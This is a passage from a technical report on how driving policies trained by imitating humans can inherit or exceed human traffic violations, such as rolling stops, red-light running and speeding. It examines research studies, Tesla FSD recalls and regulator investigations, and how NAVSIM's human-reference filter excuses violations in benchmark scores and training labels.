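These results hold separately for each situation the policy can distinguish. For example, the policy learns what people do when the junction is empty separately from what they do when a car is coming.

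In the New Zealand data, 17% of drivers stopped when there was no cross-traffic and 68% stopped when there was. A policy that samples actions from the learned distribution would reproduce both rates. A policy that always takes the most likely action would always stop when there was cross-traffic and never otherwise, treating every stop sign as a yield sign. If drivers also stop more often where a hedge blocks their view, the policy would learn to stop at the hedge and roll through where the view is clear. It would learn these exceptions from the demonstrations, without anyone programming them.

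An inherited rolling stop is easy to miss because it appears only when there is no one to give way to. A tester who always sends a car across the junction, to check that the policy gives way, would see the policy stop every time.

### When the car can't see what the driver saw

A driver who rolls through a stop sign has usually looked both ways first. The car may not have the same information, because its cameras sit in a different place or because the driver heard something. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) calls this an imitation gap. The demonstrator and the learner observe different things, so the best behavior for one may be wrong for the other. Its example is a car that learns in clear weather and then drives at the same speeds in fog.

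Suppose the policy can't detect cross-traffic, and half of the recorded approaches had some. A policy that samples its actions then learns the average of the two rates, 0.5 × 68% + 0.5 × 17% = 42.5%, and stops that often whether or not a car is coming. It makes as many full stops in total as the humans did, so an overall count of violations would show no difference. But it stops more often than they did at empty junctions and less often in front of other cars.

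A policy that always takes the most likely action does worse. It would stop only if the blended rate exceeded 50%, which requires cross-traffic in about 65% of approaches. If the junctions were quieter than that, it would never stop, even with a car coming. People mostly skip the stop when it is safe, but without the missing cue the car also skips it when it is unsafe.

Grislain and colleagues showed the basic failure in a maze. The demonstrator always knew where the goal was and walked straight to it, while the learner could see only nearby squares. The learner needed to explore, but it never learned to because no demonstration included exploration. When both had the same view, full or limited, cloning worked well. The researchers then restricted what a simulated car could see in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion dataset. Adding a penalty for crashing or leaving the road made the policy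 safer than cloning alone. But the penalty also helped when they hid nothing, so the driving results are weaker evidence of an imitation gap than the maze results.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tested the reverse change in the CARLA simulator by reducing what the demonstrator could see. Their demonstrator was a rule-based program with access to the simulator's full state, so it could brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van. They limited it to what the learner's sensors could detect, and kept the learner's design and the amount of data the same. On 36 routes of about two kilometers each, the learner's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for infractions, rose from 22.51 to 34.05. The demonstrator's score did not change.

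They also made the demonstrator more cautious. It drove slower at night and in heavy rain, and left wider margins for oncoming cars at some turns, so the gain can't all be credited to matching what the demonstrator and the imitator could see. On a second set of 220 much shorter routes, the gain was only about 1.4 points.

A policy can also copy an action whose cause is missing from the recording. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that brakes for an obstacle beyond the range of the recording vehicle's sensors. The driver does nothing wrong, but the log shows the car slowing for no visible reason. In one of the paper's examples, a simulator trained on such logs wrongly stopped a car in the middle of the road with nothing ahead of it.

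### Violations beyond the human rate

Some rolling stops come from errors in imitation, and testing a policy in situations where the human did stop is one way to find them. Liang, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities did this in *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026). Their method, COMPACT-VA, compresses a driving model's camera history so that the model can use the last five seconds without running more slowly. The longer history matters at an all-way stop, where the first car to arrive goes first, because a model that keeps only a second or two of video may have no record of which car that was.

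The researchers chose clips in which the human's car slowed to below 1 meter per second, stayed below 0.5 for at least half a second, and then accelerated. About 16% of the dataset qualified. They tested the models open-loop on 20,000 clips and counted a roll-through whenever the predicted speed never fell below 0.5 meters per second, or about 1.1 mph. The baseline, a version of NVIDIA's Alpamayo model with one second of history, rolled through in 9.0% of clips, compared with 7.0% for COMPACT-VA.

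The human stopped in every selected clip, so a perfect copy of the recorded drives would have scored zero. Some of the rolling is therefore prediction error rather than a habit copied from those clips. It isn't drift either, because the test was open-loop.

The models may still have picked up a habit from other data. They started from an Alpamayo checkpoint already trained on other driving, and Liang and colleagues don't make clear whether they then trained on the selected clips alone or on the rest of the dataset as well. If either source included people who rolled at similar junctions, part of the 7% could be inherited from them.

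Another experiment by Liang and colleagues gives better evidence of error. COMPACT-VA passes the policy a short code that summarizes what the car is likely to do next. Removing this code from a trained model raised the roll-through rate from 7.0% to 9.2%, and replacing it with a random code raised it to 8.2%. The training clips and the network's weights were the same each time, so the extra roll-throughs came from the loss of useful information.

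These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would roll through an empty junction, because they come only from clips in which the human stopped. That selection leaves out the junctions where people rolled through, which is where an inherited violation would appear.

Imitation-trained traffic simulators also break more rules than the drivers they learned from. Wang and colleagues found at least one traffic-signal violation in 20.7% of recorded scenes from the Waymo data. The share was 32.7% for GUMP and 38.8% for SMART, two simulators that generated their own traffic from the same kind of starting point. But the measure also counts cars that stay put on a green light, so part of the excess may be unexplained stopping of the kind described above rather than red-light running.

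Like the self-play policy that drove past waiting pedestrians, SimLingo, a driving model for CARLA, breaks a rule in a way that looks human, although no human demonstrated it. Its driving data came from a rule-based program. *PersonaDrive* (Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues, 2026) shows SimLingo slowing a little and turning right through a red light every time.

### A test that would separate inheritance from error

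To tell the two apart, a developer could train five copies of one model on logs with the same junctions, traffic, weather and number of examples. Only the share of rolling stops would differ, at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Each copy would then drive up to the same new junctions, some empty and some with a car coming.

The copy that never saw a rolling stop would measure error alone. Any increase in the other copies would be inherited. Let r be the share of rolls in the training set, and let e be the chance that the policy botches a stop it should have copied. A policy that samples should then roll at a rate of

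r + (1 − r)e

If e is 7%, the rate is 7% when r = 0 and about 81% when r = 0.8. If all the rolling were error, every copy would have the same rate.

The other kinds of policy would produce a jump rather than a steady rise. One that takes the likeliest action should switch from stopping to rolling when r passes 50%. One trained on squared error should cross at 5r mph, which exceeds the 0.5 meters per second threshold once r passes about 22%. The test should also record speeds, because a tester who recorded only "stopped" or "rolled" might conclude that this last policy ignored rare violations, when its speed had been rising with r from the start.

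If the training sets were built by sorting real recordings, a set with more stops would also have more traffic, because drivers who stop have more often met another car. It would be better to keep each recording and change only the speed over the last few meters, or to use a simulated driver that decides at random whether to roll. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a rule-based driver that stops with its bumper half a meter before the line, which would be suitable here although it was built for another purpose. The same project puts stop signs on the cross street in some scenes, where the car should carry on without braking. Adding such scenes would check that the policy responds to the right sign and doesn't slow down at every junction.

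Two other precautions follow from the experiments above. The copies must not start from a checkpoint already trained on human driving, because they may inherit a habit from it, as the NVIDIA models could have. Several copies also need to be trained on each training set, because chance differences between training runs can be large. Nguyen and colleagues' original learner, for example, averaged a score of 22.51 over three runs, with a reported spread of 4.42.

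No published study appears to have run this test on driving. The chess experiment has the right structure because Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on games capped at three different player ratings. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, while the one capped at 1500 did not surpass its players. So a model's mistakes need not increase or decrease with those of its demonstrators. But a chess rating combines every kind of mistake, and a test on driving would have to isolate one kind.

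*PersonaDrive* comes closest among driving studies. Srewa and colleagues asked 15 people to drive routes in a simulator three times: conservatively, neutrally and aggressively. The aggressive instructions included tailgating and cutting off merging cars. The researchers then gave one trained model two examples at a time from the style they wanted it to follow. The people drove 79% faster when told to drive aggressively than when told to drive conservatively, but the model drove only 19.8% faster, so about a quarter of the difference carried over.

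That fraction probably understates what cloning from scratch would transfer, because the model had learned from all three styles and a rule-based driver, and only the two examples changed. The model also drove on different routes from the people. Its overall driving score, which includes penalties for infractions, was almost the same in the conservative style (89.62) as in the aggressive style (88.69). The violations may still have transferred, since a score that combines route completion with every kind of infraction could easily hide a change in one of them. Counting how often the people and the model followed too closely in each style would be a more direct check.

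## Rule-breaking by driving systems on public roads

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) has rolled through stop signs and exceeded speed limits on public roads, and US regulators are investigating reports that it also runs red lights. In the version most customers use, FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible for obeying the law. Newer versions learned from recordings of human drivers, but Tesla's engineers programmed the rolling stops that led to a recall in 2022, so FSD did not learn those from human drivers.

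### The 2022 recall

In October 2020, Tesla sent the owners who were testing FSD an update with a new feature called "rolling stop". According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, a car would roll through a junction only if all of these conditions held:

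- The feature was on in the car's FSD profile settings.
- Every road into the junction had a stop sign.
- The car was already going slower than 5.6 mph.
- The car detected no relevant moving vehicles nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists either.
- It had a good enough view on the approach.
- No road into the junction had a speed limit above 30 mph.

If any condition failed, the car made a full stop.

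The recall documents show that this was almost certainly a deliberate feature. Tesla told NHTSA that it was "designed to allow" the car through without a complete stop, and NHTSA also described it as a functionality of the beta software. The maximum speed of 5.6 mph is 2.5 meters per second, the kind of round number an engineer would choose. A policy cloned from human drivers would be unlikely to have such a sharp cutoff, and it would probably also roll through stop signs at junctions where only one road has them, as people do.

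For years, Tesla's driving software relied on hundreds of thousands of lines of C++ code that engineers wrote to apply rules such as stopping on red, according to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, the company's chief executive (quoted in Greenspun, 2023). The network that learned to plan from human driving came later.

Human habits may still have shaped Tesla's rolling-stop feature. It worked only when the car was moving slowly through a quiet junction with nobody else around, which is where people are least likely to stop, and the engineers presumably knew that. But the habit reached the car through a design decision, which Tesla could reverse. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to disable the feature on all 53,822 affected cars with a software update, though it knew of no related crashes or injuries. A developer who found the same habit in a network trained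 to imitate human drivers would have no single feature to switch off.

After the recall, at least one owner blamed FSD for a rolling stop that got him a ticket (Nedelea, 2022, *Tesla Driver Says FSD Ran A Stop Sign*). When he returned to the same spot to reproduce it, the car stopped completely. He had not saved footage of the original incident, so it is hard to say what went wrong.

### Version 12 and the 0.5% figure

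With version 12, Tesla moved from hand-written driving rules to a network trained on human driving, and no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. Musk demonstrated it in August 2023 in a livestreamed drive through Palo Alto with Ashok Elluswamy, head of Tesla's Autopilot software. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk's claim that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of C++ and version 12 had almost none.

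At one stop sign, the car slowed but drove over the painted stop marker without stopping. Elluswamy said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs, citing data that Tesla had analyzed. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted on it.

Tesla's 0.5% figure has no published method and is far below independent counts, in which roughly 12% to 33% of drivers stopped fully even when there was no cross-traffic. A stricter definition could explain part of the gap. Tesla's cars record their own speed, so its analysts could have required a speed of exactly zero before the line. That rule would exclude drivers who crept forward at half a mile per hour or stopped with the bumper over the line, though someone watching from the curb might count both as stops. But even the lowest independent rate is about 24 times Tesla's figure, so a stricter definition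 probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

A policy cloned from human drivers would stop too rarely to satisfy a regulator, whether 0.5% or 15% of those drivers stop.

Even if drivers came to a full stop at only 0.5% of stop signs, Tesla would have had many good examples. Isaacson puts its fleet at almost two million cars. If each car came to just one stop sign a day, the fleet would produce about 10,000 full stops daily. The hard part would be finding them and making sure the network learned from them instead of from the other 1.99 million approaches.

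Tesla selected its training data. Dhaval Shroff, who worked on the planner, told Isaacson that the network would be better than an average driver because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well" (quoted in Greenspun). Human labelers graded the driving videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

That standard may not remove many rolling stops. Passengers give five stars for a smooth, safe trip, and a slow roll through an empty junction may feel smoother than a full stop, so a labeler could easily approve it. If the labelers had rejected every rolling stop, the network would have seen almost only full stops at stop signs, and Tesla should not have needed to train it specially to stop. Musk's remark therefore suggests that the labelers approved some rolling stops, unless the special training he described was itself a stricter selection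 of videos.

The stop sign incident in Palo Alto is the best public candidate for an inherited violation by a car on the road. Tesla says nearly all drivers roll through stop signs, and the car slowed for this one, so it probably recognized the sign. But this was a single approach, and Tesla had already trained the system not to roll. The car might also have crossed the marker because it tried to stop and braked too late. On the same drive, it almost went through a red light before Musk intervened. Few people do that, so the software was clearly making some mistakes that it hadn't copied from drivers.

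Some newer evidence comes from Europe, where Tesla has asked regulators to approve FSD. Tesla's *Article 39*, an undated web page supporting that request, reports tests on fixed routes in six cities between June and November 2025. The car passed 2,516 of 2,707 stop-sign tests, or 92.9%. This was the second-lowest pass rate of the 24 kinds of test, just above the rate for staying out of bus lanes.

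We can't tell from the 191 failures how often the car made a rolling stop. The test called for a complete stop, but the car failed only if the safety driver took over, either for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. A failure could therefore be a rolling stop or a failure to give way. If the safety driver allowed a gentle roll, the car would have passed.

The training data had also changed by then. Trained drivers, who probably stop more often than Tesla's customers do, had driven almost two million miles in Europe to collect what Tesla calls "Golden Manual" data for the network. If the European cars still roll through stop signs, the network may have learned this from customers' recordings, or it may be making errors. Tesla could find out which by comparing versions of the network trained with and without the recordings of customers approaching stop signs.

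### Speeding

Tesla openly defends the human habit of keeping up with speeding traffic. One of the exemptions it seeks in Europe would let its Full Self-Driving system drive at an "appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic conditions", even above the limit the car has detected.

To support the request, Tesla randomly sampled 708 cases in which FSD was exceeding the detected speed limit and at least one other vehicle was traveling the same way just ahead or behind. After it removed the slow-moving cases, 680 remained. In all but 12 of them, FSD was going no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic.

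This is reasonable evidence that FSD rarely races past other cars, but it doesn't show how often FSD speeds, because Tesla included only moments when FSD was already speeding. The comparison is also easy to pass. A car can't go faster than the vehicle directly in front of it for long, and if everyone nearby is speeding, a car at the median speed is speeding too.

Imitating human drivers would produce speeding, and Tesla says that the network imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". But the samples come from a function called "vision max speed", which raises the car's maximum speed above the detected limit. Allowing the car to exceed that limit was a design decision, like the rolling-stop feature. Tesla also argues that the function corrects for speed limits the car has got wrong, in which case some of the apparent speeding would be legal.

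The same uncertainty applies to a complaint about Tesla's robotaxis, which carry passengers while an automated system drives. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that the vehicles exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The agency opened a review on October 9, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). The review covers about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles, and NHTSA has no record of a crash connected to the complaint. By mid-October, it had not decided whether to grant the petition and begin a full investigation. Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026).

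How far a robotaxi exceeds the limit would help distinguish the possible causes. Suppose a school zone lowers the limit from 35 to 20 mph. A robotaxi doing 23 mph would look like a typical human speeder, who goes a little over the limit. One doing 35 mph would more likely have missed the sign or failed to recognize that the zone was active. Claims Journal also links to an earlier report that a Belgian safety group found Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. That makes misreading a serious possibility for the robotaxis too, although they run a different version of the software.

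### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by all Teslas equipped with FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 vehicles. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Nobody died. The agency grouped the reports by what the car did. (A report can appear in more than one row.)

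| Alleged behavior | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light, did not stop fully or stay stopped for it, or misread it | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered oncoming lanes, crossed a double yellow line, or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Human habits don't explain most of the red-light reports well. People rarely run red lights, so a policy trained to imitate them should rarely do so either. In at least some of the crashes, the Tesla appears to have stopped completely at the red light and then driven into the junction. A person might do this late at night on an empty road, but seldom with other cars crossing.

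Several of the incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. This suggests a local cause, such as the position of the lights or an error in the car's map, because a general habit of running red lights would appear at similar intersections everywhere. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

A network could also learn to leave a red light too early from drivers who obeyed the law. Cars in neighboring lanes usually start moving together when their light turns green, so the network might learn to go when the cars beside it go. If the next lane got a green arrow, the network would follow those cars through its own red light. There is no public evidence that this happened to Tesla's cars, but a network that copies paths without learning which light governs its lane would be prone to this error.

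Some of the red-light complaints may still reflect a habit. They include reports of cars that "failed to stop fully", which is what many people do before turning right on red. NHTSA did not count these separately, so the number among the 18 is unknown.

Cars are also unlikely to have learned from people to drive into oncoming traffic, particularly where signs forbid entry. A misread lane marking or a planning error is a more plausible cause. But people do cross double yellow lines while going straight, to get past obstacles. In an early demonstration, Tesla's learned planner had the car avoid trash bins, debris and fallen traffic cones, and Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v12 shifts away from ‘rules-based’ approach* notes that the network could do this even where it meant breaking some rules. A car that crossed the line to pass a stopped truck may have been copying good drivers, but this explanation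 is unlikely if the road was clear.

People also go straight from turn-only lanes, sometimes to jump a queue and sometimes because they notice the arrow too late. FSD might have copied either behavior, or it might have failed to detect the arrow, but the reports are too brief to show which.

The table also doesn't show how often each violation happens. People report what frightens them, so a driver whose car swerves toward oncoming traffic is much more likely to contact a regulator than one whose car rolls slowly through an empty junction. NHTSA's summary doesn't list rolling stops at stop signs as a group, but that is only weak evidence that they are rare.

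The investigation also covers every version of FSD, including those from before version 12, so hand-written code rather than human demonstrations could have caused some of the reported violations.

PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* reports Tesla's usual reply, which is that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible but is asking whether the car acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no time to intervene.

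In its European submission, Tesla also reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile on non-highway roads with FSD than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features. A human supervised FSD during those miles, and Tesla acknowledges that it could not adjust for traffic, weather or time of day. Even if FSD does crash that much less often, it could still break more traffic rules than people do.

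By December 3, 2025, complaints had risen to 62, and Tesla had submitted 14 possibly relevant crash reports. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must cover how the car classified the traffic lights, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do next.

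Those records could largely establish what caused the incidents. If the car classified a red light as green, it misread the scene. If it classified the light as red and planned to cross anyway, investigators should look at the planner and its training data. NHTSA also asked for the software version in each incident, which would help separate learned behavior from older code.

Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. The investigation's status in late 2026 is unconfirmed. The investigation is separate from one into how FSD performs in poor visibility, which NHTSA opened in October 2024 and has since upgraded to an engineering analysis.

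Public records can leave the basic facts of a crash unclear. In July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in New Jersey and hit a car that was turning left, killing the other car's 82-year-old driver. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, found that Tesla had told NHTSA that driver assistance was engaged. It is unclear whether this was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system. In either case, a copied habit of rolling through stop signs probably doesn't explain the crash, because people are much more likely to stop when another car is coming.

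### Waymo and school buses

Regulators have also investigated Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025 into incidents in which Waymo's cars failed to fully slow or stop for school buses, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own several months later. Claims Journal gives no cause for the failures.

The fact that some human drivers also pass stopped school buses is weak evidence that Waymo's cars learned to do so from them. Waymo researchers trained the experimental ChauffeurNet policy on human driving in 2018, but this doesn't establish why the company's current cars would pass a bus. Stopped school buses are also fairly rare in driving logs, so a learned system could handle them badly because it was trained on few examples. As with Tesla's red lights, it would help to know whether the car had recognized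 the bus's flashing lights before passing it.

### A deployed policy that only steers

comma.ai has described in detail how it trained a policy that people use on public roads. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, trained it on human driving, without hand-coded driving rules, for the company's open-source driver-assistance system, openpilot. Such a policy might seem certain to inherit rolling stops. But in the version they tested on the road, the network controls only the steering. Conventional adaptive cruise control sets the speed, slowing for vehicles ahead and otherwise holding the cruising speed. The researchers therefore report no results on stop signs, and they leave learned speed control to future work.

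A policy that controls only steering can still learn human habits, such as where in the lane people drive. The lane-keeping test requires the car to return to a position that a human driver would settle into, which need not be the center of the lane.

The training method illustrates why fixing drift does not fix habits. The policy drives in a simulator built around a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from the car's movements. At each step, the world model also predicts how a human would drive from the car's current position to a place the recorded driver reached a few seconds later. The policy learns to match that path, so it practices recovering from its own mistakes.

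Training in the world model worked well against drift. A policy trained only on the recordings passed 5 of 24 lane-keeping tests and 8 of 20 lane-change tests, while the policy trained in the world model passed all 24 and 19 of 20. The recordings-only policy still predicted the recorded paths more accurately, with an average error of 0.361 compared with 0.394. Goff and colleagues then collected about two months of driving from 500 users. With the policy trained in the world model, openpilot was engaged for 52% of the distance they drove.

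If comma.ai used the same method to teach speed, the policy would probably learn to roll through stop signs. A recorded driver who rolled through one is across the junction a few seconds later, and a car that stopped fully might not get that far in the same time. The world model would therefore predict a path without a full stop, and the policy would learn to match it.

The policy might not learn to run red lights from drivers who did, because the world model generates scenes that agree with the recorded future. In one of the paper's examples, it turns a traffic light green to do so. If a recorded driver had run a red light, the simulator might likewise show a green one, and the policy would learn to cross legally. The simulator could make a rolling stop legal only by removing the stop sign.

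## Benchmarks and training labels that excuse what the human driver did

A policy that rolls through stop signs can score very well on a test that compares it with a human who rolled through too. Some tests measure how far the policy's path is from the human's. Others check the path against rules but waive a rule in any scene where the human broke it. If developers use the second kind of test to label training data, the waiver can change what the policy learns.

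### Displacement error at a stop sign

Suppose a car is 4 meters before a stop line and moving at 2 meters per second, or about 4.5 mph. The recorded driver holds that speed and rolls through. One policy brakes, stops for a second one meter short of the line, and then drives on. Another accelerates gently and crosses the line at about 6 mph. The table gives each car's position in meters past the line, with negative numbers for positions before it.

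| Time | Human who rolls | Policy that stops | Policy that speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | −2 | −2 | −1.8 |
| 2 s | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 3 s | 2 | −1 | 3.8 |
| 4 s | 4 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Displacement error | – | 2.0 m | 1.5 m |

If a human driver rolls through a stop sign and a benchmark measures error as the difference from the human's driving, a policy that runs the sign even faster can score better than one that stops as the law requires. A policy that copied the human exactly would have zero error.

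If the human had stopped, stopping would have scored best. Over a whole test set, the policy that does what most drivers did therefore scores better. If 80% of the recorded drivers rolled like this one and 20% stopped like the first policy, always rolling would give an average error of 0.4 meters, and always stopping would give 1.6 meters.

Displacement error is also a poor guide to how well a policy drives in general. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop scores.

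### How NAVSIM version 2 scores a path

The same paper introduced version 2 of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that checks a planned path against rules instead of measuring its distance from the human's. It works in four steps:

1. The planner receives camera images, the car's recent motion and a command to go left, right or straight. It returns a path for the next four seconds.
2. A simulator drives the car along that path. The planner can't revise it on the way. Other vehicles react to the car, while pedestrians repeat their recorded movements.
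3. A program gives the drive nine component scores, each between 0 and 1.
4. The program combines them into one number, the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS).

| Component | What it checks | Role in the total |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | The car causes no crash | Multiplier |
| Drivable area (DAC) | The car stays on the drivable surface | Multiplier |
| Driving direction (DDC) | The car stays out of oncoming lanes | Multiplier |
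| Traffic lights (TLC) | The car doesn't enter an area closed by a red light | Multiplier |
| Ego progress (EP) | How far the car gets along its route | Weight 5 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | The car isn't about to hit anything | Weight 5 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | The car stays near the center of its lane | Weight 2 |
| History comfort (HC) | The path is smooth, given the car's recent motion | Weight 2 |
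| Extended comfort (EC) | The path is consistent with the plan made a moment earlier | Weight 2 |

*FlowR2A* (2026), which describes a planner tested on NAVSIM, writes the combination as a single formula:

EPDMS = NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5EP + 5TTC + 2LK + 2HC + 2EC) / 16

A path that fails only on lane keeping scores 14/16, or 0.875. Running a red light reduces the score to zero, because traffic light compliance (TLC) multiplies everything else.

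The full benchmark then repeats the test from about a dozen nearby positions, using synthetic camera images, to see whether the planner can recover from small errors. It gives more weight to the positions closest to where the planner's first path ended, and multiplies the result by the first score. These two-stage scores correlate strongly with closed-loop scores (r = 0.89). But the closed-loop simulator didn't support the traffic-light, lane-keeping and extended-comfort components, so Cao and colleagues left them out of that comparison.

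No component checks for stop signs or speed limits. A policy that rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction loses no points, whatever the human did, and may score higher than one that stops, because stopping reduces progress. In the example above, the policy that stopped covered 4 meters in four seconds, and the human covered 8. If 8 meters counted as full progress, the stop would reduce an otherwise perfect score from 1 to about 0.84.

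The traffic-light component checks compliance with the law, but it rarely separates good planners from bad ones. On the benchmark's leaderboard in March 2026, a baseline that ignores lights and continues at its current velocity scored 99.3% on this component in the first stage. Few of the four-second windows can therefore have required the car to stop for a light.

NAVSIM also has no labels for the individual lights and signs in its images. For *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to train a detector to add them. They found at least one light or sign in 65.1% of scenes in one NAVSIM test set. Adding a stop-sign component would require labels like these.

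### The human-reference filter

Before combining the scores, NAVSIM version 2 applies a human-reference filter, a rule that cancels a penalty when the recorded human incurred the same one. For a component with score m, *CodeWAM* (2026), another paper on a driving model, gives it as

m̃ = 1 if m_human = 0, and m̃ = m otherwise

where m_human is the score of the human's own path in the same scene. Take the path that ran a red light and scored zero. If the human's path also failed the traffic-light check, TLC becomes 1 and the total rises from 0 to a perfect 1.

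Cao and colleagues added the filter because penalizing a policy for a violation also recorded for the human driver would be unfair in two cases. The annotations may be wrong, making the driver appear to have broken a rule when they hadn't. Or the driver may have had a good reason, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. Cao and colleagues also warn that the filter could hide important failures, since "human driving is not always a gold standard for safety".

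The filter is a blunt way to excuse justified maneuvers, because it depends only on the human's score and not on what the policy did. According to *CodeWAM*, a car scores zero for driving direction if it travels 6 meters or more in an oncoming lane within one second, and one half if it travels between 2 and 6 meters. Suppose a driver swings into the oncoming lane at 7 meters per second to pass a parked truck. The human scores zero, so every policy gets full marks for direction in that scene, including one that stays in the oncoming lane for all four seconds. If the driver had passed the truck more slowly, at 5 meters per second, the human would have scored one half. The filter would then not apply, and a policy that copied this more careful maneuver would lose half of its total. (A policy that hit an oncoming car would normally still score zero, because the filter treats each component separately.)

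In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored a planner called GTRS-Dense with and without the filter on 12,146 test scenes. The filter raised the planner's total from 86.6 to 90.0 out of 100 and its lane-keeping score from 85.8 to 96.5. Early versions of the benchmark also had a bug that left some penalties in the total when the filter should have removed them. The developers fixed this in September 2025, and *DriveFuture* (2026) reports scores from before and after the fix under different names. Totals from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

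If the human reference is faulty, the filter can excuse almost any violation. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested a blind planner that drives straight ahead and ignores other traffic. It scored 79.6, higher than the 74.0 for a replay of the human's driving. With some combinations of software and processor, a numerical error in the simulator had thrown the cars kilometers off the road. Because the human's path failed too, the filter marked nearly every planner as passing on drivable area, direction and lane keeping. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3.

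The numerical error caused this failure, and in a smaller test, fixing it restored a sensible ranking even with the filter on. But the filter kept the scores looking normal. Without it, the error would have made every score terrible, and a developer would have noticed.

### Training labels made with the filter

GTRS-Dense predicts how each path in a fixed set of 16,384 candidates would score on NAVSIM's components, and uses those predictions to choose one. Its training labels came from running NAVSIM's scoring code on every candidate in 103,288 recorded scenes.

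That code included the human-reference filter. In a benchmark, the filter changes the result for the one path a planner proposed. In the training labels, it marked all 16,384 candidates as passing a component whenever the human scored zero on that component.

Guo and colleagues reran the label generator without the filter to see what it had changed. With the filter on, they could reproduce the published labels exactly for all but ten scenes, so the comparison is sound. The filter had changed labels in 12,576 scenes. In 11,237 of them, 10.9% of the whole training set, some candidates had passed a component and others had failed it. The filter changed the failures to passes, erasing a distinction that training would have used. In the remaining scenes, every candidate had failed, so the unfiltered labels gave no reason to prefer one over another.

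The table counts columns, where a column is the set of 16,384 labels for one component in one scene.

| Component | Columns changed to all passing | Of these, columns with both passes and failures before |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 9,831 |
| Traffic lights | 2,156 | 1,099 |
| Driving direction | 876 | 490 |
| Time to collision | 18 | 9 |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 5 |

Lane keeping accounts for most of these counts and isn't a legal rule here, so the counts are not rates of human rule-breaking. A path fails if it stays more than half a meter from the center of the route's lane for two seconds outside an intersection. A driver can do that while changing lanes, passing a parked car or keeping to one side of a wide lane, all of which may be legal. In about a third of the scenes with a lane-keeping distinction to erase, the human was never more than a meter from the center.

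The traffic-light figure is closer to a count of violations, but a zero may come from an error in the map or the recorded state of the light. In about half of the 2,156 cases, all 16,384 candidates failed. The candidates presumably include some that barely move, so the more likely explanations are that the car was already past the line or that the label was wrong. The 2,156 cases make up 2.1% of scenes, but this rate can't be compared with the 1.7% of drivers that the Colorado cameras recorded running red lights, because many of the scenes have no red light to run.

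Most of the excused candidates behaved differently from the human driver. In lane keeping, only 9.1% of them stayed within half a meter of the human's path. The excused candidates' maximum distance from the lane center was typically about 6 meters, compared with 1.4 meters for the human. A label meant to excuse a driver for edging around an obstacle therefore also excused paths that left the lane altogether.

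Other labels caught most of these paths. About 66% of the excused candidates also left the drivable area, and the filter changed no drivable-area labels. But about 18% had failed the lane-keeping check and passed the ones on collisions, direction, lights and the drivable area.

### What the model learned from the changed labels

Guo and colleagues then tested whether GTRS-Dense could still tell good lane keeping from bad in scenes like these. They measured this with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen passing candidate above a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

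The model's median AUC was 0.7095 on test scenes where the human had failed lane keeping, compared with 0.9807 on other test scenes with a similar number of failing candidates. This means the model put about 29% of candidate pairs in the wrong order where the filter would apply, and about 2% in the comparison scenes.

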